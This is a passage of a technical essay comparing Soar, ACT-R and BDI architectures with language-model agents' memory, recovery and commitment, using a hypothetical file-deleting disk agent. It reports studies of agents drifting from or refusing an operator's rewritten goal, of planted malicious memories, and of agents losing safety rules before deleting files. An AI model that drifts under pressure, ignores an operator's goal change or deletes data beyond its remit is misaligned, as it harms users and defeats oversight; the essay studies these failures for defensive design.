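Reflexion's notes are probably the most exposed to overgeneralisation. After a good run, a similar disk agent might save the note "old spreadsheets can go, archiving them wastes space". The note leaves out the copy on another disk, and even if it included that condition, no code would check it. Reflexion's notes help mainly when the agent retries the same task, which gives some protection because a note used only there has few chances to mislead. ExpeL draws more general insights from a batch of earlier attempts. Its reach is closer to that of chunking, but it needs a separate training stage, while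 Soar learns as it works.

Voyager's skills are JavaScript code, so they can contain real conditions. A disk skill written this way could check the log before every deletion, but it would contain only the checks that the model happened to write. A successful run shows that the code worked in one situation. If the file had no links, the code would have succeeded just as well without a check for them, which is the same problem as with the "needed" mark.

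*Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) tries to recover the missing conditions from the record of the run. A language model reads the whole run, including the agent's thoughts, and works out which decisions led to the outcome. The system then stores tips for the whole task or for single subtasks. It also learns from successes, and separates clean ones from those that took unnecessary steps. This is the nearest counterpart here to Soar's back-trace, but Soar's trace lists the facts that the rules actually tested. The record of a language model's run lists what the model wrote, which may not be what determined the action. If the agent deleted a file because of the file's name but wrote about backups, the tip will probably be about backups.

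The analogy with expensive chunks is looser. Soar uses computation whenever it matches a rule against working memory. A language model agent uses computation when the scaffold searches the library, and each retrieved skill takes up space in the context window. A library that gains an entry after every run will probably still reach a point where further entries do harm, even if each is correct.

Some designers evidently expect this too. Among the systems that Fan and Lan review, CURATOR scores each memory by its estimated benefit minus its harm, divided by its size in bytes. SkVM tracks how its compiled skills perform over many uses, rebuilds them after repeated failures and rolls back changes that made them worse. The Soar mechanism described above has no such rollback for a bad chunk and could use one. None of this shows how often reflections or skills fail in these two ways, but Soar's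 history is a reason to measure it, for example by changing one unmentioned fact between the run that produced a lesson and the run that uses it.

### Recovery systems

With chunking, a Soar agent has all the parts it needs to learn from a failure: the type of impasse, a protected place to work on it, a result in a fixed form, and a rule with conditions. Fan and Lan found recent systems that have one or two of these parts.

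PALADIN classifies tool errors and retrieves a matching recovery action, so the type of failure determines what happens next, as in Soar. But PALADIN responds after a tool call has failed, whereas Soar detects a tie before it acts. If the disk agent deletes the wrong file, the command succeeds and PALADIN has no error to classify. KnowNo is closer to Soar because it asks for help before acting when it is too uncertain. However, it relies on an accurate estimate of its uncertainty, whereas Soar's ties follow directly from the preferences.

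Shepherd provides a protected place to work by letting the system fork, revert and replay the agent's execution state. An agent could investigate a problem in a fork and leave the main run untouched. This is arguably more flexible than a Soar substate, but Shepherd doesn't link a fork to a particular type of impasse. A fork also protects only what the system can restore, so reverting it would not unsend an email that the agent had sent to a colleague.

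Replacing rules with prompts makes the most difference to the form of the result. In Soar, a tie substate returns a preference, and the fixed procedure in the state above makes the selection. A language model call usually passes its findings to another call as text, and the meaning of that text depends on how the next call interprets it. Fan and Lan warn that a generated recovery can change the agent's state before anything has validated the diagnosis. They add that a lesson from a failure may lack the conditions that make it safe to reuse, even in systems that change their later behaviour, such as Reflexion and AgentHER.

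None of the systems Fan and Lan reviewed combines a typed impasse, a protected substate, a typed return and the safe compilation of the result into a rule. This finding rests on the same provisional codes as before, so a counterexample may well exist. AgentDebugX gets partway there with a loop that detects a failure, attributes it to a cause, recovers and runs again. To test whether the full combination would work better, Fan and Lan propose having the runtime freeze the parent state, open a limited recovery branch, take back a typed result and compile a rule from it. They would count the idea as a failure if the system misdiagnosed problems, corrupted the parent state, compiled unsafe rules or repeated its mistakes as often as before.

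They also recommend that developers first make goals, uncertainty and recovery state explicit outside the prompt, and add automatic compilation of skills later. If compilation comes first, an agent may learn shortcuts whose conditions nobody can audit. The advice seems right, because a bad deletion rule repeats the damage of a single bad deletion every time it matches.

### Language models inside Soar

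Some researchers have instead put a language model, or something like one, inside a real Soar agent. *Proposal for Cognitive Architecture and Transformer Integration* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2023) suggests adding a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, as another long-term memory. It would learn from the agent's own experience and predict the next percept, thought or action. Its predictions would go into a separate buffer for Soar's rules to read, so the network could not act directly. The proposal contains no experiments and leaves open whether such a network could learn continuously without losing what it had learned before.

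Using an existing model as a source of knowledge is easier. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) describes a robot chef built around a Soar agent. The language model translates between English and the agent's symbols and supplies common-sense knowledge. The agent compares the model's answers with what it knows about the kitchen, and can ask a person before acting on them. If the model suggests the dishwasher but the agent's map of the kitchen has none, the agent can discard the suggestion. This check would miss a wrong answer that fits everything the agent knows. James Kirk and others in the same group had already worked on agents that gather knowledge from a model, but Lindes and Skiker write that little of this work had been integrated with their robot agent.

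*CogRec* (2025) uses a language model to resolve impasses. When this Soar-based recommendation agent lacks the knowledge for a decision, it sends the model a description of the impasse, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. In principle, this supplies most of what Fan and Lan found missing. But Soar's back-trace doesn't extend into the model. It can record which facts the agent's rules tested, but not which parts of the description the model's answer depended on. A rule that keeps the whole description as its conditions will hardly ever match again, while one that keeps less may be overgeneral in a way that no trace can reveal. The model might also have answered differently on another occasion, so the agent risks making one sample permanent, which Laird's requirement of determinism is meant to prevent.

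A different approach is to have the model write the rules and Soar test them. *NL2GenSym* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits Kirk, Wray and Laird with three general patterns for using a model as a knowledge source, but considers most of the earlier work conceptual, with preliminary experiments at best. In its system, one language model call, the generator, writes Soar rules from an English description. Soar runs the rules, and another call, the critic, reads the trace and suggests improvements for the next round. Both can look up Soar's documentation and example rules, and the generator is also given the best rules so far as examples.

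The tests used 100 versions of the water-jug puzzle, which involves measuring out, say, one litre with a three-litre and a five-litre jug. Without any example, the models never produced rules that worked. With a single example, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 55% of the puzzles and Qwen-Max on 66%. The full system reached 86% with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and 91% with Qwen-Max. Basic hand-written rules reached 84%, so the overall improvement was small, but there was a large difference between hard puzzles and the rest.

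| Rules | Hard puzzles solved (of 30) | Other puzzles solved (of 70) | Average decision cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 14 | 70 | 27,019 |
| Generated, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 63 | 14 |
| Generated, Qwen-Max | 26 | 65 | 16 |

The shortest solutions take about 8 cycles on average. The hand-written rules try moves with little direction until they reach the goal, and on hard puzzles they often hit the limit of 500,000 cycles. The generated rules contain useful heuristics and go almost directly to the answer, but they fail on some puzzles that the hand-written rules always solve. Yuan and colleagues did not optimise the hand-written rules, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a model would do against an expert.

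Removing the critic had the largest effect. The success rate fell by 23 percentage points, and the rules needed more than a thousand times the minimum number of cycles. Removing the documentation lowered the success rate by 17 points, and removing the growing collection of examples lowered it by 14. So the models wrote good Soar rules mainly because Soar could run each attempt and return a trace. This method suits a water-jug puzzle because the right answer, one litre in the jug, is easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm. On the shared disk, a trial run can show that a rule deletes files, but the team may not find out that it deleted the wrong file until somebody needs it.

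## What carries over from ACT-R's account of memory and choice?

In Soar, a learned rule takes effect whenever its conditions match. ACT-R also models cases where an agent knows the right fact but doesn't recall it in time, and its equations give the probability of this failure. Language model agents with a long-term memory can fail in the same way, because only some of the stored entries fit in the context, and whatever process selects them can miss the one the agent needs.

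### Buffers, chunks and productions

ACT-R stores facts in declarative memory as chunks, which are small records with named slots. (In Soar, a chunk is a learned rule.) For the agent that tidies a shared disk, one chunk might record that the budget spreadsheet has a copy on disk B. Productions read only the buffers, which hold one chunk each. The goal buffer holds the current goal, and the retrieval buffer holds the fact the agent last recalled.

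Using the fact about the copy therefore takes two steps. One production requests a chunk about backups of the budget spreadsheet. The declarative module finds the chunks that fit and puts the most active one in the retrieval buffer, where a second production can match it and delete the file. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* points out that a fact has no influence on what the agent does until it reaches a buffer.

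### Activation

Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, give this equation for the base level, the part of a chunk's activation that comes from past use:

$$B = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i^{-d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the agent has stored or retrieved the chunk, $t_i$ is the number of seconds since the $i$-th time, and $d$ is the rate of decay. Each use leaves a trace that fades quickly at first and then slowly. The full activation $A$ also includes support from the current context:

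$$A = B + \sum_j W_j S_j$$

$W_j$ is the attention on item $j$ in the buffers, and $S_j$ is the strength of the association between that item and the chunk. ACT-R adds random noise to $A$ and retrieves the chunk only if the result exceeds a threshold. The probability of retrieval $P$ and the retrieval time $T$ are

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(\tau - A)/s}}, \qquad T = F e^{-A}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, $s$ sets the amount of noise, and the latency factor $F$ converts activation into seconds.

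Suppose $d = 0.5$, $F = 1$, $\tau = -2$ and $s = 0.4$, and nothing in the context is associated with the chunk, so $A = B$. *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks* (2013) calls these values of $d$ and $s$ fairly standard. For a fact that the agent used 10 and 100 seconds ago, $B = \ln(10^{-0.5} + 100^{-0.5}) = \ln 0.416 \approx -0.88$. The table compares this fact with a safety rule, such as "never delete a file that has no backup", that the agent read once, just under three hours ago.

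| Chunk | Seconds since each use | Activation | Chance of retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent fact | 10 and 100 | −0.88 | 94% |
| Safety rule | 10,000 | −4.61 | 0.1% |
| Safety rule, just after a reminder | 10 and about 10,000 | −1.12 | 90% |
| Safety rule, 90 seconds later | 100 and about 10,000 | −2.21 | 37% |

Ignoring noise, the agent takes about 2.4 seconds to recall the recent fact. When it tries to recall the safety rule, it nearly always fails and gives up after about 7.4 seconds, the time it would take to retrieve a chunk exactly at the threshold.

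These results depend heavily on the parameters. With the default threshold of 0 in the web tool *Run ACT-R Simulation*, the agent would recall even the recent fact only about 10% of the time. A strong association between the plan to delete a file and the safety rule could help the agent recall the rule through the second term, but that term would have to add 2.6 to the rule's activation for an even chance of recall.

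In ACT-R, a chunk's activation estimates how likely it is to be useful. This is sensible for most facts, since people seldom need something they read once three hours ago. But the estimate leaves out how much harm lacking the chunk would do, which is the main consideration for a safety rule.

### Choosing a production

When several productions match the buffers, ACT-R adds noise to each one's utility and fires the one with the highest value. It learns utilities from reward:

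$$U_n = U_{n-1} + \alpha\,(R_n - U_{n-1})$$

$U_n$ is the production's utility after its $n$-th reward, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $R_n$ is the reward minus the time between firing the production and receiving the reward.

Suppose the disk agent has one production that deletes old files at once and another that checks the backup log first. Both start with a utility of 5, the learning rate is 0.2, and a tidy folder earns a reward of 10. If deleting at once takes 2 seconds, $R_n$ is 8 and the utility rises to 5.6. If checking first takes 6 seconds, $R_n$ is 4 and the utility falls to 4.8. With practice, the agent will mostly skip the check. A penalty for losing a file would correct this only if it came soon enough, because ACT-R updates the productions that have fired since the last reward, so a penalty given a month later, when someone misses the budget spreadsheet, would come too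 late.

ACT-R's utilities also have no equivalent of Soar's "prohibit" preference. An engineer who wants a firm rule should therefore write it into the deletion production's conditions, so that the production matches only when the retrieval buffer contains a confirmed backup. A memory failure then leaves the file in place. If the rule is instead a chunk the agent has to recall, a memory failure lets the deletion go ahead.

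### The goal buffer and the system prompt

Some instructions, such as "tidy the disk, but leave the finance folder alone until Friday", are too general for the conditions of one production. ACT-R would keep an instruction like this in the goal buffer, where it does not decay and productions can test it in every cycle without a retrieval. But the buffer holds only one chunk. If a production replaces the goal with a subgoal, ACT-R moves the old goal to declarative memory, where it starts to decay like any other chunk.

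In a language model agent, the nearest equivalent is the text that the scaffold puts into every call, usually the system prompt. A rule in that text is present in every call, however old it is. But once a conversation outgrows the context window, an instruction that a colleague typed into it on Monday reaches the model only if a summary includes it or a memory search finds it. The scaffold can keep standing instructions available by copying them into a record that it always loads.

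An instruction in the context still constrains a model less than a goal in the goal buffer constrains ACT-R. A production that tests the goal cannot fire if the goal doesn't match, whereas a model can violate an instruction in its context. Agents can also drift away from a goal that stays in their context. But a model is unlikely to follow an instruction about Friday that isn't there at all. The rule that decides what goes into the context is therefore part of the safety design, even if its developers think of it as a way to save space.

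### Recency, importance and relevance

The best-known rule of this kind comes from Generative Agents, the simulated town. Park and colleagues score each memory as

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

and rescale each term so that it runs from 0 to 1 across the stored memories. Recency decays exponentially, importance is the model's own rating from 1 to 10, and relevance measures how similar the memory's text is to the current situation. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), all three weights are simply 1 in the released code, and most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

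Importance improves on ACT-R here because it can keep an old safety rule competitive, but it does not guarantee that the rule will be retrieved. Suppose the rule scores 0.1 for recency, 1.0 for importance and 0.5 for relevance, a total of 1.6. A note that the agent has just listed the marketing folder might score 1.0, 0.1 and 0.8, a total of 1.9. If the prompt has room for twenty memories and the agent has just listed twenty folders, twenty such notes would fill it and leave the rule out. The relevance score is a particular weakness. Wray and colleagues observe that it relies on similar meaning and does not match the context in which the agent formed the memory. A rule about backups may therefore score low when the agent is looking at a list of old spreadsheets.

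In ACT-R, the architecture computes activation. The agent's productions can't read it or set it directly, although rehearsing a fact raises it. In Generative Agents, the same model that uses the memories also rates their importance, so if it misjudges a rule as trivial, that rule will be harder to retrieve in every later situation.

Newer designs copy ACT-R more closely. SYNAPSE stores memories as a graph and spreads activation along the links, so a memory can be retrieved through its neighbours. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes changing this kind of search so that a retrieved memory can act as a cue for others. It also proposes checking whether the agent is authorised to use a memory before computing any score, so that high activation cannot cause a forbidden memory to be retrieved.

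Other memories must always stay, which calls for something like pinning. MaRS, the memory system in *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025), lets users pin entries and see why it kept, summarised or dropped each one. *FadeMem* (2026) reports better retrieval with 45% less storage from a system that lets irrelevant details fade, so designed forgetting can help. But in the *Forgetful but Faithful* benchmark, a policy that dropped memories at random got the best overall score, which is a reason not to assume that a forgetting rule closer to human psychology works better.

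### LLM-ACTR

Researchers can also train a language model on ACT-R's behaviour. In *Cognitive LLMs*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues (2024) built an ACT-R model of a factory manager who has to cut four seconds from a production line with as few extra defects as possible. The manager can shorten either pre-assembly or assembly. The ACT-R model has 18 production rules and learns from reward, progressing from novice to expert strategies. The researchers ran it for 2,012 decisions and fine-tuned Llama-2 13B, an open language model, to predict its choices. They called the result LLM-ACTR.

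On decisions held back from training, LLM-ACTR predicted the choice correctly 66% of the time, compared with 48% for random guessing and 36% for the model without fine-tuning. This result is less impressive than it looks because, with only two options, reversing every answer of the untuned model would have been right about 64% of the time.

The experiments also give little evidence that the language model acquired ACT-R's way of deciding. When the researchers tried to predict both the manager's strategy and the choice from the language model's internal representations, accuracy was 42%. In a preliminary test, adding 240 full records of ACT-R's reasoning brought no significant improvement. The fine-tuned model learned from ACT-R's choices, and it has no ACT-R activations or utilities that an engineer could look up.

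### Memory policies learned from outcomes

Most recent work replaces a fixed formula with training the model to manage its own memory. This addresses a gap that Sumers and colleagues identified in 2023, when they called recall that adapts to the context understudied. Fan and Lan describe the change as a shift from a law of accessibility to a policy action, meaning that the agent chooses whether to store or delete a memory, just as it chooses its other actions.

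Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-R1*, trained a memory manager that responds to each new piece of information by adding, updating or deleting an entry, or by doing nothing. For example, a user adopts a dog named Buddy and later another named Scout. An untrained manager treats this as a contradiction and deletes Buddy, while the trained one merges the two facts. A second model then receives 60 retrieved memories, filters them and answers a question. The manager's reward depends only on whether that answer is correct.

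After training on 152 questions, the system scored 62.7 on a test of long conversations, as graded by another language model. Mem0, which uses only prompting, scored 45.7. A version that imitated GPT-5's memory operations reached 58.8, so much of the gain did not need reinforcement learning. *DeltaMem* (2026) notes that Memory-R1's models were trained directly on this benchmark, although Yan and colleagues also tested them on two others.

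*Agentic Memory* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgeMem, which lets a single model control both its context and its long-term store. The model can add, update, delete and retrieve memories, summarise part of the context, or filter out messages that resemble a description it supplies. Training has three stages. The model first receives useful information in casual conversation. The system then clears the context, keeps the long-term store and sends distracting messages. Finally, the model receives a question that depends on the earlier information.

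The system runs each task several times and compares the rewards. If run $k$ earns $r_k$, and the runs have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, every step of that run receives the same learning signal:

$$g_k = \frac{r_k - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A decision to store a fact in the first stage can thus get credit for a correct answer in the third, as can a useless note from the same run.

| Average score on five benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
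|---|---|---|
| No memory | 28.05% | 43.97% |
| Best other memory system | 37.14% | 45.74% |
| AgeMem's tools without training | 33.43% | 45.59% |
| AgeMem | 41.96% | 54.31% |

Training also changed how the models used their tools. On question-answering tasks, the larger model added to memory more often after training (1.64 times per task, up from 0.92) and retrieved from it less often (1.95 times, down from 2.31). It also used its filtering tool 0.31 times per task, having almost never used it before. Yu and colleagues interpret this as better storage and more selective retrieval, which is plausible given the higher scores. They trained AgeMem only on question answering and acknowledge that their tests were more controlled than real use.

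An agent trained in either way could lose a standing safety rule. Memory-R1 gets no reward for keeping the backup rule unless some question depends on it. AgeMem practises discarding text unrelated to the coming question, and the backup rule is unrelated to nearly every question until the agent is about to delete something. Neither paper tests whether such rules are lost. *Memory-R2* (2026) does instruct its manager to delete an entry only if a new fact proves it false, and never merely because it is out of date. That instruction would help, but it is again only part of a prompt.

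CURATOR keeps more of its policy in a formula. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, score each memory as

$$\rho = \frac{V - \lambda H}{b}$$

where $V$ is its estimated value, $H$ its estimated harm, $\lambda$ the weight on harm and $b$ its size in bytes. The value depends partly on how closely a memory resembles recent queries, so a rarely needed safety rule would again score low. The system learns only one component, an estimate of how much a memory helps. It judges this by whether the agent's sampled answers agree with each other, so a memory that makes the agent consistently wrong could count as helpful.

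The harm term includes a penalty for doubtful origin, with weights the designers fixed in advance so that an attacker could not shift them through training. In tests with a small model, CURATOR reduced the memory from 287 to 107 kilobytes and raised accuracy from 0.528 to 0.605. It also cut the success rate of planted malicious memories from 0.75 to zero. When the researchers removed the penalty, that rate returned to 0.75 but accuracy stayed at 0.604, so a team measuring only accuracy would not have noticed the loss of protection. Even with the penalty, attackers who forged a memory's origin succeeded up to 30% of the time.

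### Inspecting a formula and testing a policy

An engineer can work out from ACT-R's equations, before running anything, that a rule read once will be almost impossible to retrieve three hours later. The equations also make mistakes easy to find. Stocco and colleagues and the LLM-ACTR paper both print the utility update with a wrong sign, and trying a few numbers shows that the utility would then diverge instead of settling near the reward. The errors are probably only in the text. The theory can still be hard to inspect, and *Understanding ACT-R* (2013) criticizes parts of it, including the decay rate, for varying between publications without explanation.

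Psychologists could also check these equations against response times, a check that language model agents lack. In ACT-R, the decay rate affects both how often people recall something and how long they take, so a value chosen to match the errors could predict the wrong response times. Stocco and colleagues think ACT-R researchers could use such data more rigorously, but the data do constrain the model. In a typical agent, a database search takes about the same time for an old memory as for a new one. The latency equation therefore has nothing to predict, and developers can adjust the decay rate until a benchmark score improves. Fan and Lan found no modern system that combines activation, retrieval time and the usefulness of actions in one law.

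Without human data, there is no particular reason to think the borrowed equation is right, so developers have to justify it by how the agent behaves. Even with such data, they could not settle what a safe agent should remember, because people forget safety rules too.

A learned policy has no equation to work through. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) contrasts readable and learned policies and suggests combining them, with a readable policy as the starting point or constraint for a learned one. Logs of what the agent retrieved help only partly. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) shows that if two memories have the same retrieval history, nobody can tell from the log which of them was useful. For example, if the disk agent always retrieves the backup rule together with a note on file ages, the log cannot show whether the agent could safely lose one of them.

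The remaining option is to run experiments. A team could give the disk agent the backup rule, fill several days with unrelated work, and then present it with an old file that has no backup. Before looking at what the agent does, they should check whether the rule is in the context, because a cautious model might spare the file for some other reason. They would need to repeat the test with other rules and other kinds of work, and again whenever the policy learns something new. For the few rules that matter most, it is simpler to have the scaffold insert them every time the agent proposes a deletion.

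## Can a language model agent hold an intention?

Even when an instruction is included in every call, the model can act on something else in the context instead. Suppose the disk agent is halfway through the finance folder when a message mentions that the marketing folder is full. The agent may switch folders, switch back after the next message, and leave both half done. A person who intended to finish the finance folder first would normally do so. Research on BDI agents worked out what such a commitment does and when an agent should give it up.

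### What intentions do

In Bratman's view, an intention settles a question that desires leave open. The disk agent can want both to tidy the finance folder and to free up space quickly, even if it can't do both today. Once it intends to tidy the finance folder, it has to work out the smaller steps. It also stops considering options incompatible with the plan, such as moving the whole folder to another disk this afternoon. It doesn't reopen the question without cause, because, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* summarises Bratman, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up.

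All of this saves effort, which matters to any agent that has to think while the world changes. *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposed a design for artificial agents in which a major role of plans is to limit further reasoning. A filter discards new options that conflict with existing plans, unless an override lets one through because it looks important enough at first sight. For the disk agent, the filter would discard a request to tidy another folder, while an alert that the backup disk is failing should trigger the override.

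### The BDI loop

Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, describe the standard cycle of sensing, belief revision, option generation and filtering. With the checks on existing intentions written out, it looks roughly like this:

```
repeat:
    beliefs = revise(beliefs, sense())
    if released(intention, beliefs):
        intention = none
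    if intention is none or worth_reconsidering(intention, beliefs):
        desires   = generate_options(beliefs, intention)
        intention = filter(desires, beliefs, intention)
        plan      = select_plan(plan_library, intention, beliefs)
    execute the next step of plan
```

Desires may contradict each other, but the intentions that pass the filter have to be consistent.

The function `released` contains the conditions that end a commitment. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) used such conditions to specify how an agent is committed to its goals. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguished three commitment strategies. The last two columns apply these strategies to an agent that intends to tidy the finance folder.

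| Strategy | The agent drops the intention when | Someone locks the folder for good | The team no longer wants it tidied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying | Keeps tidying |
| Single-minded | It has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Stops | Keeps tidying |
| Open-minded | Either of these, or it no longer has the desire | Stops | Stops, if the news changes its desires |

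Open-minded commitment is the easiest kind for people to correct but also the easiest for an attacker to exploit, because a planted message that changes the agent's desires would also make the agent drop its intention.

### Bold and cautious agents

The function `worth_reconsidering` is harder to specify. Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions, but it usually can't know that without deliberating. Researchers therefore compared simple policies for when to deliberate. They used Tileworld, a simulation that Pollack and Ringuette built to test such policies and described in *Introducing The Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a grid, takes tiles to holes and avoids obstacles, while objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets.

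In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They measured the share of available points each agent scored. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans they rarely changed. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had already disappeared.

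In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer version, where the agent also had to refuel and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. The experiment tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate. The gap was largest at medium rates and not statistically significant at the two extremes.

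Pollack's explanation is that in a slow world the agent has few distractions and plenty of time to consider them. When the world changes faster, time spent deliberating does more harm, so commitment helps more. In a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so it loses more each time it filters out a good opportunity.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether caution is ever the better strategy, perhaps because they used different tasks and different versions of the filter. Both found that the value of commitment depends on how fast the world changes. In both, the agents' commitment was a setting in code that events on the grid could not change.

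### Goal drift

ReAct's loop contains neither of the two checks and stores no intention. The agent stays on course only if each call to the model happens to continue what earlier calls began. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured how well agents stay on course this way. Their agents managed a simulated investment fund under a system prompt that set one of two goals, maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. For 30 simulated quarters, the agents then received news articles and emails that promoted the other goal but never ordered them to switch.

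The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without pressure:

$$GD = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the baseline run, and $\phi_e$ is the same share in the run under pressure. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

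A second test gave the agent a temporary goal of pursuing profit until the fund met a set condition, after which it was to return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some of which had a temporary phase of 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (word fragments). In the hardest conditions, however, it failed to sell a few old stocks. Arike and colleagues count any failure here as drift from the original goal. In BDI terms, the agent also failed to drop a subgoal whose end condition had been met, so it was too persistent in pursuing the subgoal and not persistent enough in pursuing the original goal.

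Consistent with this reading, the agents seem to have drifted because they copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, not simply because they lost sight of a distant instruction. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's own turns with meaningless sentences, drift increased with the number of such turns. However, most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

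In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the original pressure, these models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a simulation in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without extended reasoning kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the stated goal. Something similar could happen when a scaffold hands a long task from a cheap model to a better one.

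In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to change the agent's goal from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. Sonnet without extended reasoning had earlier resisted 30 steps of pressure to abandon its goal, so it would have looked safe in a test for drift alone, even though it did not adopt the new goal its operator set. Each setting had only about ten runs, and newer models may well do better.

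### Settling too early

An agent can also keep the right goal but settle too soon on a wrong way of reaching it. The disk agent might decide from a folder's name that it contains old drafts, and then interpret every later file listing based on that assumption. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs of this in a ReAct agent that used Llama-3.1-70B. The agent answered 100 questions ten times each, typically in about 12 steps. For each question, Mehta and Datta compared the model's hidden states (the values it computes internally) at the fourth step across runs.

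Runs with more similar hidden states later varied less in length, with a correlation of −0.35. Much of this correlation arose because the runs had read the same documents. More importantly, although the measure shows that the agent has settled, it did not distinguish questions the agent usually got right from those it consistently got wrong.

In that experiment, the agent answered 64 questions correctly in all ten runs and 23 incorrectly in all ten. Strict scoring probably inflated the count of 23, so it is not a reliable measure of premature commitment. Those errors limited accuracy to at most 77%, yet the same kind of agent scored 92% in a later part of the study that matched answers more leniently. Mehta and Datta also never observed an agent rejecting evidence that would have corrected it. Drift scores therefore exist for several models, but there is no comparable figure for premature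 commitment.

Settling also happens within a single call. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured which action a model would choose if it had to answer at various points in its reasoning, and found that this preference typically stopped changing about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text also announced a choice, the preference almost always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) found the same order for answers, including wrong ones. A scaffold that requests a written intention at the end of the reasoning may therefore record a choice the model made much earlier, and whether the written reasons are faithful is a separate question.

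This kind of settling is weaker than an intention in Bratman's sense, because it ends with the call. The next call starts from the text the scaffold passes on.

### One rule for both errors

Fan and Lan describe goal drift and premature commitment as opposite risks. If the agent reconsiders often, it has more chances to notice a mistake, but distractions also have more chances to pull it away. A simple model makes the trade-off concrete. Suppose the agent reconsiders every $k$ steps, each reconsideration costs as much as $C$ steps of work, and in each step there is a small probability $q$ that the current plan becomes pointless. The agent then wastes $k/2$ steps on average before it notices. The expected loss per step is

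$$\frac{C}{k} + \frac{qk}{2}$$

and it is lowest when $k = \sqrt{2C/q}$. With $C = 1$ and $q = 0.01$, the agent should reconsider about every 14 steps. If the world changes four times as fast, it should do so about every 7.

For a language model agent, $C$ should include the risk that the model drops a good plan. If this happens in 2% of reconsiderations and loses the agent 100 steps each time, $C$ rises from 1 to 3, and the best interval rises from 14 steps to about 24. An easily distracted agent should therefore reconsider less often than other agents, even though its plans are no better than theirs.

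The formula also assumes that an agent will drop a pointless plan once it reconsiders it. But Wray and colleagues note that chat models tend to resist major changes of direction and do not reliably withdraw earlier conclusions, so asking "should you continue?" may just produce another reason to continue. Some memory systems avoid this indirectly by deleting old context, which removes the pattern the model would follow, but the deleted text may include the goal.

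A partial way out is to apply different rules to goals and methods. Fan and Lan propose that a diagnosis of failure should be able to change how the agent works without silently changing what it is committed to. The disk agent could freely give up on searching the log and ask a colleague about backups instead, but it would need a person's approval to stop protecting files without backups. A temporary goal would still need its own release condition, as the investment tests show. (All of this assumes that the goal was the right one to begin with.)

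### BDI agents with language models inside

Agiollo and Omicini observe that many language model agents keep a textual description of the world that works much like a BDI belief base, even if their developers never use the term. They object to a trend they call eliminativism, in which developers drop concepts such as intention because a powerful model seems to make them unnecessary. Hybrid agents keep these concepts as explicit parts but differ in how much control those parts have.

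| System | What code acts on directly | What a model interprets as text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatBDI | The beliefs, plans and intentions of an ordinary BDI program | Conversation, which the model translates to and from the program's messages |
| NatBDI | The BDI cycle, with a learned policy as a fallback | Beliefs and hand-written plans in plain language |
| BDI Ontology with SEMAS | Beliefs, desires and intentions as structured records, and the rules that use them | The ontology's definitions, in separate experiments with a language model |
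| Utah agent | The order of steps, a store of named facts, most completion checks and a limit on cycles | The goal, the choice of plan and the work inside each step |

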